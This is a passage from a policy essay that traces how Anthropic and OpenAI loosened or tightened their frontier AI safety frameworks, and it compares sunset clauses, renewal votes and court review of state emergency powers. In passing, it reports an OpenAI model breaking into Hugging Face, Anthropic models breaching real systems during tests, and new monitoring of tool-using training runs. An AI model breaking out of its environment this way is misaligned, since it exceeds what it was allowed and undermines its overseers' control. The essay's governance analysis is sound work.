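Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic treated cyberattacks. In 2023 the company had called for stronger safeguards on any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it named cyberattacks as an example. In 2024 it set specific thresholds for weapons and AI research, but moved cyberattacks to a list of capabilities to investigate. It thought the right threshold was still unclear and that similar capabilities might help defenders. By the summer of 2026, cyberattacks were the most urgent worry at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic still had no threshold for them.

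Version 2.0 was stricter in some respects. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

### A narrower security standard before a launch

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a 2023 commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before training models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not appear in neat groups, and it recorded the decision in its changelog.

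On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, a set of safeguards meant mainly to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing or misusing a model. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also excluded the insiders who could most easily steal a model, meaning anyone who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

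Anthropic called this a minor revision. It justified it by saying that large numbers of people might use an unfiltered model to make weapons, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. But a single thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unfiltered model, much as the person who leaked Meta's LLaMA did in 2023.

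Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. Nobody has shown that the launch caused the change. But if Anthropic could not have met the broader standard by then, the change let it avoid delaying the release or admitting a breach.

### What version 3.0 removed

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It cited a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead.

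Anthropic's thresholds for weapons show how much the company gave up. It now recommends that any developer whose model could help create weapons far worse than Covid-19 should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. It thinks this would probably require security close to level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, a level meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it did not design to stop such hackers. It is unusually candid in publishing this lower guarantee alongside the standard it thinks the danger calls for.

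Anthropic's account of the old policy is less accurate. It wrote that it had previously committed to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That was broadly true of the 2023 policy, but the version it was replacing had for 16 months included a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a reckless competitor appeared. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and repeated those words in July 2026.

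Critics can also point to the timing. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out. Anthropic still published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so it was not trying to avoid that duty. But in 2024 it had expected that a model which dramatically sped up AI research would require security against theft by states, so the old policy was about to become much more expensive to follow.

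### The versions since February

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also promised the trustees regular briefings. In February it had offered only to consult them on reviewers. These changes help the trustees find out about a problem but don't let them stop a release.

Other revisions were mixed. In May Anthropic extended its threshold for novel weapons, which had covered only disasters much worse than Covid-19, to include comparable ones. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace scarce experts, not just significantly help a team.

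In July Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research. If AI systems doing research only kept the pace of AI progress steady when it would otherwise have halved, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement. This aim is reasonable, but Anthropic's promises to delay development when it is well ahead, or when its rivals are careful, apply only to models above the threshold. A higher threshold therefore makes those promises less likely to apply, even though their wording stays the same.

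| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Competitor clause; tests every six months instead of three; no promise to plan finances for a pause | Outside compliance review; doubtful models treated as dangerous |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests early | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Insiders with access to model weights outside the security standard | None |
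| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause | Regular Risk Reports; outside review in some cases |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | Explicit statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | New powers for the Trust |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Weapons threshold requires a more capable model | Weapons threshold covers smaller disasters |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see unredacted reports, instead of all regular-clearance staff; narrower research threshold | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

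Anthropic added some safeguards in almost every version, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. But most of the additions concern reporting and review, while Anthropic removed several requirements about what it must do before it trains or releases a model.

### An exception that became the rule?

A critic can describe this history as an exception that gradually replaced the rule. In 2023, a rival's recklessness did not excuse Anthropic from its promise. In 2024, a footnote made it an excuse under certain conditions. By 2026, the prospect of a reckless rival was enough for Anthropic to withdraw the promise altogether.

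Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", the image Elster took from Ulysses. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thought it had been easy to get the wrong impression.

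Karnofsky is right that Anthropic never bound itself irrevocably, because the board could always change the policy. But the texts only partly support his claim about the warnings. From October 2024, the competitor clause contained one. In 2023, the closest equivalent was the emergency clause, which concerned a reckless bad actor such as a rogue state. Anthropic rejected ordinary competition as an excuse in the same document, and it also wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level. A reader in 2023 therefore had good reason to think that Anthropic would keep the main promise.

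GovAI offers a different defence, that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. A promise that nobody intends to keep can do harm, for example by persuading a legislator that the industry already restrains itself. On this view, Anthropic publicly corrected a rule that would have failed, before a crisis forced it to.

This is the best argument for the rewrite, but it assumes that the old rule would have failed. Anthropic never tried pausing alone, so nobody knows whether it would have lost the lead, or whether a rival or a government would have responded by slowing down too. Anthropic also had partial control over whether it kept its promise. And it could have chosen something between an unconditional promise and none, by keeping the pause as the default and using the competitor clause when it had evidence of a reckless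 rival.

GovAI values the new Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding comparable safeguards.

### Updating a promise and breaking it

Anthropic's defenders can also argue that a company does not violate its policy by updating it. The distinction matters because a developer that secretly breaks a rule deceives everyone who relied on it, whereas publishing a new rule gives them a chance to object or leave. Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy from the start, and it made the 2026 rewrite public.

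But the distinction matters less when the company that made the promise can also rewrite it. A borrower's record of never missing a payment would do little to reassure a lender if the borrower could change the due date without the lender's agreement.

It therefore helps to ask how close the company was to breaking the old rule when it changed it. Anthropic finished tests three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed and lower-quality work. The delay was harmless and the reason was sensible, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by giving itself more time. It introduced the insider exclusion eight days before releasing a model under the newly narrowed standard. The February 2026 rewrite came before any known breach, which makes it easier to defend as a correction. Yet a promise to pause is only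 useful once pausing would hurt the developer, so a developer that withdraws the promise as that point approaches has kept it only while it was easy to keep.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's emergency in the summer of 2026 led to tighter safeguards. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately paused research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

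Some of the training had resumed by August 19, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The largest run was still on hold. OpenAI set no date for restarting it and said only that it first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. It is unclear whether or when the run resumed. In late September, the company was still working out what safety documentation it wanted before major training runs, so the hold may have been turning into a permanent requirement.

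Several other measures had no end date. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. Before July it did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning in which they use tools, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

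Emergency measures that increase safety can also outlast the emergency. But OpenAI had not yet written its measures into its Preparedness Framework when it announced them, so it could have relaxed them without amending the framework.

Outsiders have some reason to doubt OpenAI's motives for the delay. Liu reports that some people online suspected a marketing exercise, or a cover for a training run that was going badly, and that outsiders could hardly tell whether they were right. However, OpenAI was under commercial pressure to speed up. Its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion and Anthropic's revenue was far higher. Slowing down hurts a company in that position, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the delay would affect later releases and not the next one.

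OpenAI handled its own framework less well. On August 18 it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios. OpenAI had expected to finish the update before any model became Critical, but apparently had not done so when Astra was designated Critical on September 1, so it judged its first Critical model under rules it had already decided to replace.

Anthropic disclosed that summer that its models had also breached real systems during tests, but it saw no need to pause. Version 3.0 of its policy probably does not explain the difference between the two companies. The policy had contained no threshold for cyberattacks since 2024, so the version that 3.0 replaced in February would probably not have required a pause over cyber capabilities either.

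### Less time for testing

Some of the loosening happened without a policy change. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed competition for the shorter testing time.

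OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may explain much of the reduction, because a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. The explanation is less convincing for dangers that people find only by experimenting. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the process.

OpenAI invoked no exception in either case and needed none, because it had not promised a minimum testing period. Each release also changed product teams' expectations of how long testing should take.

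### How the loosening happened

A state usually extends an emergency power by renewing it. No frontier developer has done this, because none has publicly declared an exception that would need renewing. Anthropic kept its competitor clause through two revisions without using it.

The history of Anthropic's policy looks more like France's decision to write its emergency powers into ordinary law. But France had used its powers for two years, and its parliament could look at what officials had done with them. Anthropic moved the reasoning behind its exception into the main policy without ever having tested the exception, so it had no evidence of whether lowering its safeguards in response to a rival would have been necessary, or how much risk it would have added.

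Shorter testing is an example of people getting used to a lower standard. This may be more common than changing a written policy, because it leaves so little evidence. The public can compare two versions of Anthropic's policy, but it learned about OpenAI's testing schedule only because people talked to journalists.

The evidence that one company's exception sets a precedent for others is weaker. OpenAI published its competitor clause six months after Anthropic's, which fits GovAI's worry about imitation, but both companies faced the same competitors and could have reached the same idea separately. Google DeepMind, by contrast, dropped some of its competitor language in September 2025. The retreat was only partial, but it shows that a developer can give up a competitor exception voluntarily.

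Anthropic could do the same with its promise to pause. It has revised the policy four times since February 2026 without restoring the promise, although it added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

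## Do expiry dates and renewal votes work?

A sunset clause makes an exception lapse unless someone renews it, so its supporters need a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to end it. Suppose three members of a seven-member board want to keep an exception, three want to end it and one can't decide. Neither side has the four votes it needs, so the exception ends if it has a sunset clause and continues if it doesn't.

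Whoever drafts the clause has to choose how long the exception lasts before it needs renewal, who may renew it, how large a majority they need and what evidence they must see. The clause should also say that the exception ends if nobody acts, because otherwise a cancelled meeting might extend it.

An expiry date can help a bad exception win approval, because people accept a power more readily if they believe it is temporary.

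### Renewal by the president alone

In the early 1970s a US Senate committee began to study the effects of ending a national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". It found that three other emergencies were also still in force, including one over a postal strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, as reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress in the preceding 90 days. The president doesn't need anyone's consent or have to present evidence. Congress intended to provide the check itself. Each chamber was to meet every six months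 to consider a vote on ending the emergency, and simple majorities in both could end it without the president's signature.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court made that power unusable in 1983. *INS v. Chadha* concerned a man whom immigration officials had allowed to stay in the country until the House of Representatives voted to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can overrule the executive only by legislating, which requires "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*). In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so an emergency can continue as long as the president and 34 of the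 100 senators support it.

The 1985 amendment made a practical difference in 2019, when majorities in both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress lacked the votes to override him. Under the 1976 rule, the emergency would have ended. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, had argued that it would make little practical difference, because a president and a Congress that disagreed would reach an impasse either way.

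One chamber can also decline to vote. The Senate voted 50–46 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, but *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*, from Senator Kaine's office, notes that the House had already blocked all such measures for months. When the House voted to end that emergency in February 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations expected another veto.

Congress has mostly ignored the six-month reviews. The Congressional Research Service found two reviews of the Iran emergency by a Senate committee in 1980, and no public record of another review for about 25 years. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies. Only one became law, and it ended the Covid-19 emergency a month before President Biden planned to end it.

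The number of national emergencies has grown from 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*) to 48 in early 2026, by The Preamble's count. President Carter declared the oldest, now 47 years old, on November 14, 1979, after Iranians took American diplomats hostage, and presidents kept renewing it after Iran released the hostages in 1981. The White House renewed it for another year on November 3 because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries were still carrying out agreements from 1981 (*Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran*, 2026). Some emergencies are renewed with less explanation. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that Trump extended his national energy emergency in January without giving any further reasons.

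These figures make the Act look worse than it is. Most of the emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions, which many members of Congress support, so they may have stayed silent partly because they agree. The annual deadline also ends powers that nobody wants to keep. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists several emergencies that no president renewed, such as the one over swine flu in 2009. Before 1976, such an emergency could have stayed in force for decades because everyone had forgotten it. But the deadline does little to limit a power that the president wants to keep, because the president decides whether to renew it.

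Automatic expiry also needs someone to enforce it. According to the Brennan Center, a separate emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the government renewed it anyway.

Reformers want to reverse the default, so that an emergency would end within weeks unless Congress approved it. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, says the idea has support from both parties. But FAS (2019) pointed out that a leading bill exempted emergencies declared under the main sanctions law, which made up all but three of the 34 then in force. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that two legal scholars, Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver, proposed in November that emergencies have short expiry periods and require congressional approval.

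### The Patriot Act's expiry dates

Renewal by a legislature is a stronger check, but the PATRIOT Act of 2001 shows how slowly it can work. Congress set 16 of the Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, which helped win over legislators who had doubts. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006.

Of the remaining two, one let investigators keep listening to a suspect who switched phones, and the other let them demand business records. Congress kept both temporary, along with a 2004 power to monitor foreign terrorism suspects who had no known link to a foreign group. It extended or revived the business records power nine times between 2005 and 2019.

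Several of those votes took place before the most important evidence was public. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using this power to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Most of the public, and probably many legislators, had not known this when Congress renewed the power in 2010 and 2011.

Once people did know, the deadline helped the critics. The three powers lapsed on June 1, 2015, because the Senate could not agree on a renewal. Congress restored them the next day, but with a ban on bulk collection. Without a deadline, the critics would have had to pass a new law while the old power stayed in force. The powers lapsed again in March 2020, and the House and Senate passed different renewal bills that spring but never reconciled them. Investigators could still use the powers in investigations that had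 begun before the deadline.

Two of the original 16 provisions expired, after more than 18 years. That is a poor result for a sunset clause, though the 2015 reform was valuable and probably would not have happened as soon without the clause.

### South Africa's 21 days

In June 1986 South Africa's apartheid government declared a nationwide state of emergency, which it renewed every year until 1990. The 1996 constitution makes such renewals much harder. An emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last no more than three months. The Assembly must debate each extension in public before voting. A majority of its members can approve the first extension, but every later one needs 60%.

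A fixed percentage requirement restrains a government only if the government controls fewer seats than that. The African National Congress held more than 60% of the Assembly from 1994 to 2019, so for most of the time the constitution has been in force, it could have renewed an emergency without any opposition votes.

No South African government has declared an emergency under the constitution's rules. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. It was due to lapse after three months, but a minister could extend it a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted just over two years. Under the constitutional rules, an emergency of that length would have needed about eight votes in parliament, all but one of them requiring a 60% majority.

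The government had a fair reason to use the statute, since declaring an emergency would have let it suspend constitutional rights and the statute did not. But this meant that the strict emergency rules had no effect on a long and severe lockdown. A developer with a strict emergency clause and a lenient rule on temporary departures, like the one in Anthropic's current policy, would probably use the lenient rule too.

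### Ackerman's rising majorities

The American law professor Bruce Ackerman took South Africa's idea further in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He would let the president act alone for a week or two. Congress could then continue the emergency for two or three months by a simple majority. It would need 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on.

Ackerman expects fear to produce large majorities at first and then fade. A government that wants to keep its extra powers must therefore persuade more and more of its opponents, who have the least to gain from those powers. He thinks most of them will agree if the danger is real and lasting.

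| Rule | First period | Each renewal | Who renews | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | 1 year | 1 year | President | None |
| PATRIOT Act, business records | About 4 years | 5 weeks to 4½ years | Congress | Simple |
| South Africa | 21 days | Up to 3 months | National Assembly | More than half of members, then 60% |
| Ackerman's proposal | 1 to 2 weeks | About 2 months | Congress | Simple, then 60%, 70% and 80% |

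Critics can object that a small minority could end a state of emergency while the danger is still real. If renewal needs 80% of the vote, just over a fifth of the legislature can block it or demand an unrelated favour in return for its support. Large majorities are also easy to reach while people are frightened. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1, and a second attack during an emergency could produce a similar vote.

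A government might also avoid the higher voting thresholds by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another, which would start again at a simple majority. Or it could write the powers into ordinary law, as France did in 2017. Ackerman's scheme makes this second option more tempting over time, because an ordinary statute still needs only a simple majority when an extension needs 80%. To prevent this, a developer that copied the scheme would have to make its safety framework at least as hard to amend as the exception is to renew.

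The percentages would also need adjusting for a company. On a board of seven, a simple majority is four votes, 60% and 70% both come to five, and 80% is six. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust filled all four of its seats on Anthropic's board, a renewal that required four votes would need support from at least one of the Trust's directors. A five-vote threshold would need at least two of them, and a six-vote threshold at least three. This increase is meaningful only if the directors form independent views.

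### How long would an exception last?

How long an exception lasts depends heavily on the chance that each renewal passes. Suppose an exception runs for 90 days and each renewal adds another 90. If every renewal passes with probability 0.9, the exception lasts an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 periods, or 900 days.

Suppose the first renewal still has a 0.9 chance of passing, but the chance falls to 0.7 at the second vote, 0.5 at the third, and 0.3 from the fourth onward. The expected number of periods is 1 + 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.7) + (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5) + …, or about 2.98, so the exception lasts about 270 days on average. The table adds two cases with shorter periods.

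| Length of period | Chance of each renewal | Average duration | Lasts beyond 360 days | Lasts beyond 720 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.9 | 900 days | 66% | 43% |
| 90 days | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, then 0.3 | About 270 days | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 30 days | 0.9 | 300 days | 28% | 8% |
| 30 days | 0.97 | 1,000 days | 69% | 48% |

Cutting the period to 30 days works almost as well on average as lowering the chance of renewal, provided that the board takes each vote seriously. If monthly votes become a formality and the chance of renewal rises to 0.97, the exception lasts longer than it did with 90-day periods. The US record suggests that renewals can easily become a formality. US presidents have renewed the Iran emergency 47 times. If each renewal had a 0.9 chance, the chance of its lasting this long would have been 0.7%. It is the oldest of dozens of emergencies, so luck probably played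 some part, but the chance that a president renews an emergency is probably close to 1.

The model doesn't account for whether the emergency is real. Falling renewal probabilities would end an exception during a real two-year crisis as surely as during a false one, so a shorter average exception is not always better. The model also assumes that requiring a higher majority lowers the chance of renewal, but it may not on a board that usually votes unanimously. The chance of renewal could also rise over time if customers come to depend on the exception. Finally, the model treats a lapse as final, although the developer might declare a new emergency the next day.

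### Days, releases or computing power

More can change in ninety days for an AI developer than for a parliament. In that time, a rival with weak safeguards may have strengthened them, or the developer may have replaced the model its board had in mind when it approved the exception.

A limit in days is simple and easy for anyone to check, but it doesn't account for what the developer does in the meantime. During a 30-day suspension, a company could train a much more capable model and run it under safeguards that its board had lowered for a weaker one.

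The developer could instead tie the exception to one named model, so that it ends with the next release. This suits the evidence better, because tests of a safeguard apply to the model tested. But the developer decides what counts as a new model. It could keep updating the old one under the same name, or use a stronger model internally without releasing it.

An exception could lapse after the developer had done a set amount of further training, measured in compute (the number of calculations used to train a model). The EU's AI Act already uses training compute as a trigger, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A compute limit would cover internal models as well, and it would take effect during development, when there is still time to change course. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue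 that AI governance often comes only after design choices have had effects that are hard to undo.

Some companies would reach a compute limit much faster than others, though. With 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a developer would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days. With 5,000 chips, it would take about two months. Better training methods also let a developer get more ability from the same amount of compute, and outsiders can't easily check how much compute a developer has used.

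An exception should probably cover one named model and end after a fixed number of days or a fixed amount of further training, whichever comes first. The limit in days should be the backstop, since outsiders can check it without the company's help. Thirty days seems more suitable than 90 for most exceptions, though a cyberattack might call for a week or two.

Whoever votes on a renewal should see evidence gathered since the last vote. If the developer lowered its safeguards because of a rival's model, it should test the rival's current model rather than resubmit the original report. A notice like the one renewing the US national emergency on Iran, which cites agreements from 1981, would not be enough.

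Developers can build the expiry date into their software, which gives them an advantage over states. If a company gives emergency responders unfiltered access during a cyberattack, it can issue access keys that stop working after 14 days. To extend the access, someone would have to deliberately issue new keys, which would leave a record.

### What must the developer restore?

Ending a power doesn't necessarily undo what people did with it. Under the National Emergencies Act, the end of an emergency does not affect actions the government has already taken, or rights and penalties that already exist. This protects people who relied on the law at the time, but a similar rule would leave a serious loophole in an AI developer's safety commitments. If the developer released a model after shortened tests, the model might stay on the market for years after the exception expired.

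A developer should restore its safeguards for existing models as well as future ones. It should finish the tests it skipped, and withdraw the model or limit its use if the results are bad. It should also end any special access it granted and turn monitoring back on. It should return to the standard that applied the day before the exception began, not the one in force at the latest renewal.

Some customers will need time to adjust when access expires. If a hospital's security team relies on unfiltered access, ending it abruptly could be dangerous, and the board would feel pressure to renew. The developer can reduce that pressure by agreeing, when it first grants access, to a short handover period in which existing users can finish their work but no new users can join.

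The board should consider the risk of leaked model weights before it approves the first suspension period, because refusing to approve a second won't recover weights that have leaked.

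## Who can review a claimed emergency?

A renewal vote is a weak check if the voters know only what management tells them. States usually add an outside reviewer, most often a court. But judges have sometimes declined to review claimed emergencies. Comparing those cases with the ones judges did review helps identify what a reviewer of AI developers would need.

### Courts that deferred

In 1940 the British home secretary, Sir John Anderson, detained a businessman, Robert Liversidge, under a wartime regulation. The regulation allowed this if the minister had "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile associations. Liversidge sued and asked for Anderson's reasons. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled 4–1 that the minister's own belief was enough if he held it in good faith. Lord Atkin, who dissented, thought this made the word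 "reasonable" meaningless. In 1979 another law lord, Lord Diplock, said the majority had been wrong, though perhaps excusably.

Three years after *Liversidge*, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had defied a military order excluding people of Japanese descent from much of the West Coast. The majority in *Korematsu v. United States* relied on the army's judgment that the danger was real. Government lawyers had not told the justices that other federal agencies disputed the army's claims about Japanese Americans signalling to enemy ships. Researchers later found documents showing this, and a federal judge threw out the conviction in 1983.

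In *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* (1976), India's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that courts could not check whether a detention was lawful during the emergency. Indira Gandhi's government had declared the emergency, jailed thousands of opponents without trial and suspended the right to ask a court to protect life and liberty. Nine regional high courts had held that they could still review detentions, and the ruling overturned their decisions. The dissenter, Justice H. R. Khanna, was next in line to be chief justice, but the government passed him over nine months later and he resigned. In 1978 parliament amended the constitution so that no emergency can suspend the right to ask a court to protect life and liberty.

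The British and American judges could have demanded evidence but chose not to. In India, the government had also retaliated against judges who ruled against it. An auditor who depends on a developer for access and fees could similarly choose not to demand evidence, and could fear losing that access and income after an unfavorable finding.

### Courts that refused

The House of Lords was much less deferential in December 2004, when it ruled on the foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain was holding without trial, many of them in Belmarsh prison. Eight of the nine judges found against the government, but only one of them, Lord Hoffmann, denied that there was an emergency. Most of the others accepted the government's view of the threat but objected, as the European Court of Human Rights later did, that detaining only foreigners left British suspects free. The government also let the detainees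 leave for any country that would take them, which was hard to reconcile with its claim that they were dangerous.

The judges could see this inconsistency without second-guessing secret intelligence. They also had a statute, the Human Rights Act 1998, that let them test whether the detentions were proportionate. They could declare the detention law incompatible with human rights, but they could not free the men. Parliament replaced the law three months later with restrictions such as curfews.

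Colombia's Constitutional Court reviews every emergency decree, even if nobody sues. The 1991 constitution requires the government to send the court each decree the day after issuing it, and if the government doesn't, the court takes up the decree anyway. In December 2009 President Álvaro Uribe declared a social emergency over the finances of the health system. The court struck the declaration down in April 2010 because the problems were long-standing and the government could have dealt with them through ordinary legislation. An AI developer that called competition an emergency would face the same objection.

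In South Korea, both the National Assembly and the Constitutional Court reviewed President Yoon Suk-yeol's declaration of martial law of December 3, 2024. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Lawmakers got past police and soldiers and voted 190–0 to end it less than three hours after the announcement. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. All eight judges rejected his argument that the declaration was a political decision they could not review, and found that his disputes with the opposition over budgets and impeachments were not a national emergency. The court took four months, which would have been far too long if the Assembly had not already acted.

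### The pandemic

Posner and Vermeule argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law does little to restrain a modern president and that most of the restraint comes from politics. In reply, Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed how roughly 100 countries governed during Covid-19 in *The Bound Executive* (2021), and found that in most of them a legislature, a court or a regional government constrained the national executive in some way.

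Ginsburg and Versteeg describe courts reviewing emergency measures in several ways. Some insisted on proper procedure. Kosovo's Constitutional Court, for example, ruled in March 2020 that the government could not restrict movement across the country without a statute authorizing it. Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government's security service could not keep tracking infected people's phones unless the Knesset passed a law. Other courts weighed restrictions against their benefits, or ordered governments to do more. In Malawi, a judge blocked a lockdown after campaigners complained that the government had made no provision for people who would lose their incomes.

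Counting checks does not measure how much each one changed what a government did. The pandemic was also unusually easy to review, because infection figures came out daily and judges could compare their government's measures with its neighbours'. A developer's evidence about its models is mostly private, so the war on terror is probably a closer comparison.

### California's SB 53

A court can review a developer's suspension only if it might break a law. The most directly relevant law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It requires frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that suspended a safeguard its framework required would normally be in breach.

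SB 53 lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. It doesn't set a minimum standard for the safeguards or prohibit exceptions. A developer that put a broad emergency clause in its framework, and then suspended its commitments as the clause allowed, would presumably be complying with the law.

A developer could also avoid a breach by amending its framework before departing from it. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It might have to reveal something sooner if it released a new model, because by the release date it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow the framework.

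SB 53 contains no emergency defence. Its exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith covers what a developer tells the public, not a failure to follow its own safety framework. But the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the Pentagon signed a contract that required a model without certain safeguards, California might be unable to enforce the Act against the developer.

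The law also covers fewer safety commitments than it seems to. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires, and Anthropic likewise addresses the law in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. So if OpenAI ignored the rule in its Preparedness Framework about halting development of a Critical model, it would not necessarily violate SB 53. It could still be liable if it misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

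Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes, based on the revenue it reported for the second quarter of 2026. A court might count several violations, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI find it legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. Their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, partly because companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions. The scores measure the companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, but a judge asked to enforce a framework would start from the same text.

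The attorney general may also not find out about a suspension, because SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and a suspension is not in itself an incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that under SB 53 even the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or injury. LawAI wants California to require reports when a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt.

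### New York's RAISE Act

New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As in California, a developer that suspended its framework would be in breach unless the framework's text permitted suspension or the developer amended it first. There is no emergency defence in either state. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the earlier version set them at $10 million and $30 million.

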